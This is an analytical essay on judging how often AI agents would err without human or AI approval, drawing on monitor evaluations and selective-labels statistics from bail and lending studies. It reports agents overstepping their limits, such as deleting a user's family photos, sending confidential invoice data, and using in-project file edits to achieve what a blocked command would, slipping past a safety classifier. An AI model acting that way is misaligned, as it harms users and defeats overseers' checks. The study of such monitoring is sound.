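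People also agree too readily for reasons other than fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view. An approval prompt always presents the agent's proposal first. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they adjusted their scrutiny according to how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how little time they had. If a good record leads people to check less, they will block fewer actions, and the record will improve even if the agent doesn't.

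Many prompts also give the approver little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains.

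People do reject an agent's proposals when they have something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may simply be more open to disagreement than commands, but a manager who relied on the rejection rate would still reach very different conclusions about the same agent depending on which kind of request he counted.

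### When the approver is an AI model

An AI reviewer does not show this fatigue. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed flat regardless of session length. Interpreting its decisions still requires knowing its detection rate and false-block rate.

In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing model denied 7 of 720 actions, a block rate of just under 1 percent. Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on requests that human users had approved, and it accepted 99.1 percent of them. If all of those requests were harmless, the false-block rate is 0.9 percent, and 720 harmless actions would produce six or seven denials. The agent could therefore have proposed nothing harmful and still received seven denials. If instead every denial was correct and the reviewer detects 90 percent of harmful actions, about 1.1 percent of the agent's actions were harmful.

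The 90 percent figure comes from OpenAI's synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3 percent of cases with planted instructions for the agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional misses were not serious enough to deny. Results on synthetic cases can show which kinds of danger a reviewer recognises, but not how often those dangers arise in real work or whether real ones look like the invented ones.

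Anthropic assembled a set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier would have let through 17 percent of them, or about 9. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions is a bigger limitation. The set includes only actions that an employee denied at the time or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody later questioned. We can't tell from the set why people overlooked those actions. If the danger was subtle, the classifier would probably miss a larger share of them too, and its true miss rate would be above 17 percent. But if people overlooked them because they were tired, the actions might be no harder for the classifier than the 52 in the set.

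The classifier's block rate also depends on how cautious Anthropic makes it. A fast filter flags actions, and a slower second stage checks the flagged ones. Adding the second stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, but raised the miss rate on the 52 overeager actions from 6.6 to 17 percent. Switching off the second stage would block many times more actions, even if the agent proposed the same ones.

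In an independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. The test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about which systems the agent could touch or how much damage an action might do. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used very different kinds of work. Part of the gap arose because the classifier does not check the agent's edits to files inside the project, and agents sometimes used such edits to do what a dangerous command would have done.

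Among the actions the classifier examined, it blocked about 30 percent of the harmful ones and 32 percent of the harmless ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails when these two rates are equal, and here they are nearly equal. On similar work, the number of blocks would be almost useless for estimating how many harmful actions the agent had proposed. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

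### Harm among the approved actions

If only interventions count as errors, every approved action counts as a success, even if it does harm that takes a long time to appear or that nobody looks for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

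Sometimes the approver could not have recognised the harm from the prompt. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a report to a company's auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the report with invoice details that the user had said must not leave the company. Anyone who checks only the tool, the filename and the recipient will approve the request, and the log may never show that anything went wrong.

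Conversations with chatbots suggest that users rarely report failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to classify 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled about 63 percent of them as failures, and in 79 percent of those it found no sign from the user that there was a problem. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, failures were much less common, but most still drew no sign of a problem from the user. Harm from an agent's actions can be easier to notice, since a deleted database is harder to overlook than a wrong answer in a chat, but an organisation that learns of harm only through complaints will still miss some of it. If half the harmful approved actions in the ledger never came to light, the true number would be 96 instead of 48.

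Developers can accept more of an agent's code even when it contains more security flaws. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the code saved to the project, developers kept 65 percent of what it produced, compared with 56 percent in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automated scan found about three times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in the first group's code as in the second's, although the projects may have differed in other ways and the scanner detects only certain kinds of flaw.

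Some seriously harmful actions in Anthropic's traffic got past manual approval. The company used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic examined only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. People may also choose different modes for different work.

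## How tightly can the log bound the error rate without approval?

An approval log can put bounds on the unsupervised error rate even if nobody knows how good the approvers were. In the ledger of 10,000 proposals, 48 approved actions did harm, and approvers stopped or changed 400 others. The log doesn't show what those 400 would have done if carried out as proposed. The unsupervised error rate is therefore between 0.48 percent (48 in 10,000), if all 400 would have been harmless, and 4.48 percent (448 in 10,000), if all 400 would have been harmful.

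Statisticians call these two figures worst-case bounds. They require no assumption about how approvers decided, but they are valid only if somebody has found all the harm among the approved actions. If another 48 harmful approved actions had gone unnoticed, the range would be 0.96 to 4.96 percent.

### More data of the same kind

The economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis of such bounds in 1989. Manski recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that three statisticians had suggested something similar in 1954 for surveys that some people do not answer. One of them, William Cochran, later played the idea down because the results were too imprecise to be useful.

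The general formula shows where the imprecision comes from. Let e be the approved-action error rate, b the share of proposals that approvers block or rewrite, and m the unknown share of those that would have been harmful. Then the unsupervised error rate is r = (1 − b)·e + b·m. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1:

(1 − b)·e ≤ r ≤ (1 − b)·e + b

The range is b wide, where b is the intervention share, or 4 percentage points in the ledger. A log ten times as long would have about 4,000 interventions in 100,000 proposals, and the range would still be 4 points wide. Manski calls this kind of uncertainty an identification problem, as distinct from the statistical imprecision of a small sample, which shrinks as data accumulate. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, worst-case bounds improve only with a better type of data, such as data with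 fewer missing outcomes.

This is a serious obstacle when the harm in question is rare. Suppose an organisation will let an agent act alone only if at most 1 in 10,000 of its actions would be harmful. The agent in the ledger has already failed, with 48 harmful actions. But even if none of its 9,600 approved actions had done any harm, the range would be 0 to 4 percent, and the top of that range is 400 times the tolerance. Logging a million proposals would not narrow the range if approvers intervened in the same share of them. To certify this tolerance from worst-case bounds alone, approvers would have to intervene in no more than 1 proposal in 10,000, and few organisations would bother to have approvers who intervened so rarely. In OpenAI's snapshot, most actions never reached the AI reviewer and it denied only 7 of 10,000, but even that is seven times too many for this tolerance.

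Sample size matters too, but it is the easier problem. With no interventions, an organisation would need about 30,000 harmless actions in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. A busy agent might take that many actions in a few weeks.

The bounds are more useful for rejecting an agent. Anyone who can tolerate an error rate of at most 0.1 percent can reject the agent in the ledger without knowing anything about the 400 interventions, because the lower bound is 0.48 percent.

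### When one action could do unlimited damage

An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but the average loss per action may have no upper limit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that worst-case bounds do not apply when the outcome has no limit.

Suppose the 48 harmful actions in the ledger cost $200 each, or $9,600 in total. If none of the 400 missing actions could have cost more than $500, they add at most $200,000, and the average loss lies between $0.96 and $20.96 per proposal. If one of the 400 was instead a blocked command that would have destroyed a database worth $5 million, that action alone raises the upper bound by about $500 per proposal. If nobody can put a ceiling on what a blocked action might have cost, the average loss has no upper bound, however many low-cost actions the log contains.

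A rule outside the log can cap the damage from each action. For example, a payment system might reject any refund over $500, whoever approves it. Access to a company's production servers has no such natural limit, and the actions that could do the most damage there are probably the ones that approvers are most careful to block.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To get a narrower range, the analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He is especially critical of the common assumption that outcomes are missing at random, which he considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. That assumption would reduce the ledger's range to a single number, 0.5 percent. Weaker assumptions leave a range, as the table shows.

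| Assumption about the 400 stopped or changed actions | How many would be harmful | Unsupervised error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 400 | 0.48% to 4.48% |
| At least as often harmful as approved actions | 2 to 400 | 0.50% to 4.48% |
| The same, with odds of harm at most 10 times as high | 2 to 19 | 0.50% to 0.67% |
| The same, with odds of harm at most 199 times as high | 2 to 200 | 0.50% to 2.48% |

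The second row assumes that approvers do no worse than chance, meaning that they stop at least as large a share of harmful actions as of harmless ones. This raises the lower bound by only 0.02 points and leaves the upper bound, the one that matters for safety, unchanged. The assumption seems mild, and most approvers whose performance researchers have measured meet it, although Claude Code's auto mode narrowly failed to on ambiguous tasks.

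Lowering the upper bound requires assuming a limit on how much worse the stopped or changed actions could be than the approved ones. One way to set this limit is with odds, the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. The ledger's approved actions include 48 harmful and 9,552 harmless ones, so their odds are 1 to 199. If the odds among the 400 stopped or changed actions are at most ten times as high, or 10 to 199, then at most about 19 of them would have been harmful.

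A factor of ten is less cautious than it may sound, because here it implies that at least 95 percent of the approvers' interventions were unnecessary. If half the interventions were justified, the odds of harm among the stopped actions would be even, or 199 times the odds among the approved ones. When approved actions are very rarely harmful, even moderately skilled approvers will produce a very large odds ratio.

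Tests with actions already known to be harmful or harmless can show whether a given factor is realistic. Let s again be the share of harmful actions that approvers stop and f the share of harmless ones. The ratio between the odds of harm among stopped actions and among approved actions is then:

odds ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [f / (1 − f)]

The share of the agent's proposals that are harmful cancels out of the formula. A test in which half the actions are harmful can therefore inform an assumption about real work in which very few are, as long as the approvers are equally good at telling the two kinds apart in both settings. The next table applies the formula to results from the previous section. Its last column gives the ledger's upper bound, assuming the organisation's approvers were no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones than those in the test.

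| Approvers in the test | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Odds ratio | Ledger's upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's auto mode, on ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% | 0.9 | 0.50% |
| Volunteers with a conventional approval prompt | 45% | 8% | 9 | 0.66% |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 24 | 0.90% |
| OpenAI's reviewing model | 90.3% | 0.9% | about 1,000 | 3.8% |

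The upper bound is higher when approvers are better, because a larger share of the actions they stopped was probably dangerous. A limit of ten would suit the volunteers with the conventional prompt but would be badly wrong for OpenAI's reviewer. An organisation would need to test its own approvers on actions like those they normally see.

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a factor can start from the highest error rate the organisation would tolerate. If that rate is 1 percent, the limit is 100 harmful actions in 10,000. Approved actions account for 48 of these, so the agent meets the standard if no more than 52 of the 400 interventions, or 13 percent, prevented harm. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 30. People who know the approvers' work can then discuss whether more than 13 percent of their interventions prevented harm, which is easier to judge than an odds ratio.

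### Bounds for each kind of action

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put assumptions of this sort into a general framework. Let X again be everything recorded about a case. For each value of X, the analyst sets limits on δ(X), the difference between the rate of bad outcomes among cases that were turned away and the rate among cases that were accepted. In the terms of an approval log:

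r(X) = e(X) + b(X)·δ(X)

r(X), e(X) and b(X) are the unsupervised error rate, the approved-action error rate and the intervention share for actions of type X. Setting δ(X) to zero means assuming that outcomes are missing at random. Letting it take any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Most useful assumptions lie between these two.

In the earlier example of 800 small refunds and 200 large ones, approvers allowed 700 small refunds, of which 1 percent were harmful, and 100 large ones, of which 10 percent were. The worst-case bounds on the harmful share of all 1,000 refunds are 1.7 and 21.7 percent. If the blocked refunds of each size were between one and three times as likely to be harmful as the approved refunds of that size, 1 to 1.25 percent of all small refunds and 10 to 20 percent of all large ones would be harmful. The overall rate would then be 2.8 to 5.0 percent.

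Besides a fixed ratio, the limits on δ(X) can come from a substitute outcome that exists for every case, such as whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. For an agent, the substitute might be an automated scan that flags risky commands, run on every proposal. This works only if the scan is as accurate for the actions that approvers stopped as for the ones they let through. If approvers stop actions because of dangers that the scan can't detect, it will be less accurate for the stopped actions, which are the ones the analyst needs it for. Rambachan and colleagues also derive limits from the random assignment of cases to different decision-makers.

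They tested the framework on 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They measured a credit score's error as the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome. The error was 0.143 if unfunded applicants would have defaulted as often as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics. If unfunded applicants might have defaulted up to twice as often, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182.

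Some conclusions held despite considerable uncertainty about the missing outcomes. The score was less accurate for people with below-median incomes, with an error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the rest. The bounds for the two groups overlapped only when Rambachan and colleagues allowed unfunded applicants to be 1.69 times as likely to default. A bank's risk experts can debate whether that factor is plausible.

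The ranges were fairly narrow, even though two thirds of the outcomes were missing, because a factor of two is a strong assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for loans, particularly because some unfunded applicants had been offered a loan and turned it down. It is much harder to defend for an approver whose job is to catch harmful actions. For the ledger, a factor of two would give an upper bound of 0.52 percent, but the true factor is 100 if half of the interventions prevented harm.

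The framework also needs some approved cases of every kind. For actions that approvers always block, such as deleting a production database, the possible error rate still ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

### Comparing two rules

The log can sometimes show which of two rules is better even when it can't show how often either is wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this idea for algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. Wherever an outcome is missing, the method assumes that the existing algorithm's decision would have been correct, which is the assumption most favourable to that algorithm. If an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The paper gives a test for whether such an alternative exists and a way to construct one.

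Suppose a company has a filter that stops all refunds above $100, and is considering raising the limit to $500. It has approvers review 930 refunds between $100 and $500. They approve 910, of which 10 turn out to be harmful, and block 20. The assumption most favourable to the existing limit is that all 20 would have been harmful. Even then, the existing limit would stop 900 harmless refunds, while the new one would let through 30 harmful ones. The new limit is better unless a harmful refund is more than 30 times as bad as a needless stop.

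This works because most of the refunds on which the two filters disagree have known outcomes. The formal results also require the data to include both good and bad outcomes for every kind of case, so they don't apply to actions that approvers always block.

### A judge, an algorithm and a system that never ran

The closest precedent for judging an agent that has never worked alone is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which used a randomised trial to compare a judge with an algorithm that had only given advice. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

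The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk that they will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a new violent crime. A fixed formula then uses the scores to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. The judge always made the final decision.

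An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of cases in which the judge and the algorithm agreed and disagreed, out of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Judge not shown the advice | Judge shown the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
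| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The researchers wanted to know how each person would behave if released on a signature bond. They could observe this only when the judge chose that bond. Someone given cash bail might pay it and go free, but their behaviour would then follow from a different decision, much like the outcome of a rewritten action.

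Even so, the trial can show exactly how much the advice changed the judge's accuracy. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both halves of the trial. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond, which puts their good behaviour on record, or cash bail they did not need. So if the rate of these successful releases is 2 percentage points higher in one half, the rate of needless cash bail must be 2 points lower there. The difference in mistaken releases can be read directly from the records. In his commentary on the paper, D'Amour points out that the combined result is a weighted sum of the change in how often people are released and the change in how often a release goes wrong, both of which practitioners already track.

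The algorithm acting alone is harder to assess because it didn't make the decisions in any group of cases. In D'Amour's terms, the judge is a "live" system, whose decisions have real consequences but which nobody can rerun on old cases. The algorithm is "offline", meaning that anyone can calculate what it would have decided in an old case, but that decision had no effect.

The paper's Theorem 3 gives bounds on the difference between the two. Let J be the judge's decision and M the algorithm's recommendation, each 0 for a signature bond and 1 for cash bail. Let Y = 1 if the person would commit misconduct after release on a signature bond. A mistaken release costs 1 and a needless cash bail costs ℓ, and R is the average cost of a way of deciding. If the analyst uses only one half of the trial and ignores people's recorded characteristics, the theorem becomes:

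K − ℓ·q ≤ R(algorithm) − R(judge) ≤ K + q

where K = ℓ·P(M = 1, J = 0, Y = 0) − P(M = 1, J = 0, Y = 1) and q = P(M = 0, J = 1).

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same mistakes, so those mistakes cancel out. K covers people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. Their behaviour is on record, so the analyst knows who was right. q is the share of people who received cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Relative to the judge's, the algorithm's average loss rises by q if all of them would have committed misconduct and falls by ℓ·q if none would have, so the range is (1 + ℓ)·q wide. With the two kinds of mistake weighted equally, the width is about 19 percentage points for the cases without advice and about 15 for the cases with it.

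The full theorem combines both halves of the trial, and its range has the width:

(1 + ℓ) × [P(M = 0) − max P(M = 0, J = 0, Y = 1) − max P(M = 0, J = 0, Y = 0)]

Each maximum is the larger of the values in the two halves, so the analyst uses whichever half reveals more misconduct among people the algorithm would release and, separately, whichever half reveals more good behaviour. D'Amour explains why the analyst can combine these two groups but can't add up everything from both halves. People with different outcomes cannot be the same people, so combining them counts no one twice. But nobody knows how many people with the same outcome the judge would have released both with and without the advice, so adding them up could count some of them twice. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the bounds separately for people with different recorded characteristics and then average them, which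 can narrow the range further.

The advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. For new violent crime, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied ℓ, the weight given to a needless cash bail relative to a mistaken release, from 0.01 to 100. The judge was preferable when ℓ was at least 0.35 for violent crime and at least 1.63 for missed court dates. Below those thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the results did not favour the algorithm at any value of ℓ.

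The same data can be used to assess systems that were not in the trial, as long as someone can calculate what they would have decided. The researchers gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the same facts about each person and asked it to choose. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and less accurate overall. It is an old model, so this is weak evidence of what current ones would do. The researchers describe all of these results as an illustration of the method, because they had only interim data from the trial.

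### Applying the method to an agent

An agent is in the opposite position from the algorithm in Dane County. The bounds could show that the algorithm was worse because it was usually the harsher of the two. In the cases without advice, it recommended cash bail 195 times when the judge chose a signature bond, and those 195 people's behaviour was on record. An agent without an approver runs everything it proposes, so it is never harsher than the approver. In the notation above, M is always 0, K is zero and q is the intervention share b:

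−ℓ·b ≤ R(agent alone) − R(agent with approver) ≤ b

This range always includes zero, so if decisions are judged only by whether they were right, one ordinary approval log can never show whether removing the approver would make things better or worse.

An organisation could narrow the bounds with a randomised trial that shows approvers a risk warning for a random half of the proposals and a plain prompt for the rest. Suppose approvers let through 96 percent of proposals in both halves. In the plain-prompt half, 1.5 percent of proposals are approved and harmful, and 94.5 percent are approved and harmless. In the warning half, the figures are 0.5 and 95.5 percent. Because the halves are comparable, at least 1.5 percent of the agent's proposals must be harmful and at least 95.5 percent harmless. The unsupervised error rate is therefore between 1.5 and 4.5 percent, a range of 3 points, whereas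 either half alone would give a range of 4. Comparing strict and lenient approvers can narrow the range in a similar way.

The method also assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it. That was reasonable in Dane County as long as the people arrested did not know whether the judge had seen the advice. It is less reasonable when an approver makes a backup before allowing a risky command. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assumed that one case does not affect another, and used only first arrests to make this more credible. An agent's next proposal often depends on what happened to its last one, so the bounds apply to single actions and not to whole tasks.

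The researchers also judge each decision only by what would have happened after a release. They acknowledge as a limitation that this leaves out any harm cash bail itself causes. The equivalent for an agent is harm caused by an intervention, such as an application crashing because an approver refused to restart it. If such harm is common, removing the approver could be safer than the comparison suggests.

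### When the bounds are good enough

A wide range can still be enough to decide whether to keep the approver if little is at stake. Removing the approver can add at most b × L to the average loss per action, where L is the most that any one stopped or changed action could have cost. If checking an action costs more than b × L, the organisation would save money by removing the approver, even if every intervention had prevented the largest possible loss.

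Suppose an agent proposes 20,000 refunds, the payment system caps each at $50, and approvers intervene in 100. Without the approvers, the extra loss would have been at most 100 × $50, or $5,000. If each check costs $0.50, checking all 20,000 refunds costs $10,000. Provided that future refunds resemble past ones and the cap holds, the organisation can stop checking these refunds without knowing the agent's error rate or whether any of the 100 interventions was justified.

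The decision is less clear if the greatest possible loss exceeds the cost of checking. Manski then recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Let c be the cost of checking one action. Keeping the approver wastes at most c, if no intervention was needed. Removing her costs at most b × L − c more than keeping her, if every intervention was needed. Under this rule, it is therefore better to remove the approver when b × L is less than 2c. In the ledger, where b is 4 percent, checks at $0.50 each would be worth dropping if every possible loss from an action were below $25. For an agent that can delete a production database, L is so large that it is better to keep the approver even if interventions are very rare.

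## Can differences between strict and lenient approvers fill the gap?

A lenient approver may allow an action that a stricter colleague would block, and the log then records its outcome. If proposals are assigned to approvers at random, both receive the same mix, so the lenient approver's log shows the typical outcomes of the kinds of action that the strict one blocks. The outcome of any particular blocked action remains unknown.

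Suppose a company sends 20,000 of an agent's proposals to two approvers at random, 10,000 to each. The strict approver lets 9,200 (92 percent) run unchanged, and 30 of those do harm, or 0.3 percent of the 10,000 she received. The lenient approver lets 9,900 (99 percent) run unchanged, and 120 of those do harm, or 1.2 percent of the 10,000. The agent is equally dangerous in both halves, so the difference in harm comes from the approvers.

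### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses the lenient approver's log to test a stricter rule. Suppose the company wants to know whether its filter, which scores the risk of each proposal, would do better than the strict approver if it approved the same share of proposals, 92 percent.

The analyst ranks the most lenient approver's 9,900 approved actions by the filter's score. He removes the riskiest 700, leaving 9,200, or 92 percent of what she received, and counts the harmful actions that remain. If those 700 include 100 of the 120 harmful actions, 20 remain, or 0.2 percent of all the proposals she received. The strict approver's figure was 0.3 percent, for a comparable set of proposals and the same number of interventions.

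The analyst never has to guess a missing outcome, however much unrecorded information the approvers used. However, the 0.2 percent reflects the lenient approver and the filter working together, because she had already stopped or changed 100 actions before the filter ranked any. Suppose the filter alone would have let 40 of those through. Their outcomes are unknown, and if all 40 were harmful, the filter would do worse than the strict approver. For this reason, Rambachan and colleagues describe contraction as returning a single point from the range of values that the data allow. This uncertainty is smaller when the lenient approver stops fewer actions.

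Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied contraction to bail decisions in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, and sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group, and its rate of missed court dates was 9.9 percent lower. Starting from the people the most lenient judges had released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1 percent reduction by jailing the full 6.6 points more. The strictest group jailed 22.3 points more than the most lenient group, and its rate of missed court dates was 30.7 percent lower. The algorithm could have matched that reduction by jailing 11.2 points more.

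The study is better known for finding that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. These figures come from a separate simulation in which the algorithm could release people whom judges had jailed. Contraction can't evaluate such releases, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records.

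Removing an agent's approver creates the same difficulty. In a contraction, the company removes the number of actions the new rule would stop, minus the number the lenient approver already stopped. Without an approver, no actions are stopped, so the company would have to remove 0 − 100 = −100 actions, which means adding 100 actions that never ran. Contraction can help a company decide whether to replace a strict approver with a filter, but it can't evaluate a rule looser than the most lenient approver's.

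### The approver as an instrument

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) calls contraction a heuristic and makes the comparison more formal. It treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This requires that decision-makers differ in what they allow, that their assignment is unrelated to how risky the cases are, and that they affect the recorded outcome only through their decisions.

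Under these conditions, every approver's log gives worst-case bounds on the same unsupervised error rate. Let Z be the approver who received the proposal and r the unsupervised error rate. Then:

largest P(approve and harmful | Z) ≤ r ≤ 1 − largest P(approve and harmless | Z)

Each "largest" means the highest value for any approver. In the example, the strict approver's log alone gives a range of 0.3 to 8.3 percent, and the lenient approver's log alone gives 1.2 to 2.2 percent. Combining the logs also gives 1.2 to 2.2 percent, so the strict approver's log does not narrow the range here.

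A second approver helps more if the two are lenient about different things. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are refunds and half are server commands. One approver lets through 99.5 percent of refunds and 90 percent of commands, and the other does the reverse. Each stops or changes 5.25 percent of proposals, so either log alone gives a range 5.25 points wide. Taking the refund bounds from the first approver and the command bounds from the second narrows the range to 0.5 points. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds of this kind, calculated separately for cases with different recorded characteristics.

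Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the data determine the error rate exactly. With two approvers, the formula is the difference in harm divided by the difference in approvals:

r = (1.2 − 0.3) / (99 − 92) = 12.9 percent

That can't be right, because we already know from the lenient approver's log that at most 2.2 percent of the agent's proposals are harmful. The formula is valid only if leniency changes the treatment of dangerous and safe actions equally, so that the actions approvers disagree about are no riskier than the rest. But approvers presumably disagree mostly about actions that look doubtful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for an exact answer are overly strong, and derive bounds for when those conditions fail.

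The 12.9 percent is the share of harmful actions among the extra 7 percent of proposals that only the lenient approver lets through, if the lenient approver would allow everything that the strict one allows. Economists call this condition monotonicity, and the bounds don't depend on it. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely to hold across decision-makers. A database engineer may approve a command that an accountant would reject, but reject a refund that the accountant would approve.

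### An approver who blocks nothing

If one approver received a random share of the proposals and approved all of them, we could measure the unsupervised error rate directly from her cases. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) use this idea to estimate how many of all defendants, including those jailed, would miss court or be arrested again if released. No judge released everyone, so they extrapolated from judges who released many defendants to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who would release them all.

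Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges in New York City, where 73 percent of defendants went free before trial. For each judge, they calculated the share of defendants released and the share of those released who later missed court or were arrested. The second share tended to be higher for more lenient judges. The researchers drew a line through the judges' results and read off its value at a release rate of 100 percent. They also tried a quadratic curve and a "local linear" fit, which relies mainly on the judges closest to 100 percent. Because the study was about discrimination, they did this separately by race.

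| Estimated misconduct if everyone were released | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case bounds, all judges together | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The rates among released defendants were about 27 and 33 percent, so all three methods suggest that the jailed defendants were riskier. The methods' estimates differ by at most about 4 points, much less than the width of the bounds. Arnold and colleagues also tested the approach on the misconduct predicted from a defendant's recorded characteristics, which they could calculate for everyone. Extrapolating from released defendants came close to the true average across all defendants. A company could run the same test with an automated risk score for every proposal, although this wouldn't detect errors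 caused by information missing from the score.

For the company's agent, raising the approval rate from 92 to 99 percent added 0.9 points of harm, or about 0.13 points for each extra point of approvals. Continuing that straight line for one more point gives an unsupervised error rate of about 1.3 percent. (Fitting the line to the error rates among approved actions, as Arnold and colleagues did with released defendants, also gives 1.3 percent.)

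This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that 12.9 percent of the final 1 percent of proposals are harmful, the same share as in the previous 7 percent, but even the lenient approver stopped or changed those final proposals. If half of them would have been harmful, the rate is 1.7 percent. Two approvers also can't show whether harm rises in a straight line with the approval rate, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose a third approver lets 96 percent of her proposals run and 0.6 percent do harm. Harm then rises faster as approvals approach 100 percent, and a quadratic curve through the three points gives a rate of about 1.5 percent.

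Extrapolating to 100 percent approval covers a shorter distance here than in New York, where judges released 73 percent of defendants, but a small group of unusual cases can distort the result more. The New York judges almost always denied bail for murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug charges, which made up about 0.8 percent of cases. Even if every one of those defendants would have committed misconduct, they would account for less than 1 point of a misconduct rate above 30 percent. If approvers always blocked 0.8 percent of an agent's proposals and all of those were dangerous, they would contribute 0.8 points to a rate for which the straight-line estimate is only 1.3 percent. Comparing approvers would not reveal this, because none of those actions ever ran.

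### Who reviews which actions

Defendants in New York get a bail judge almost at random, because judges rotate through shifts and courtrooms and most defendants appear soon after arrest. Arnold and colleagues still grouped cases by courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year, and compared judges only within each group. They dropped 191,647 cases, mainly because the groups were too small or had only one judge. They found no clear evidence that lenient judges had received different kinds of defendant from strict ones.

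The person who sets an agent's task usually approves its actions too. A senior engineer may supervise changes to live servers while a new colleague supervises a test project. If the senior engineer blocks more actions and still sees more harm, that may be because her agent has more dangerous work. To make approvers comparable, a company could put proposals into a shared queue and assign each one at random among the approvers qualified to judge it.

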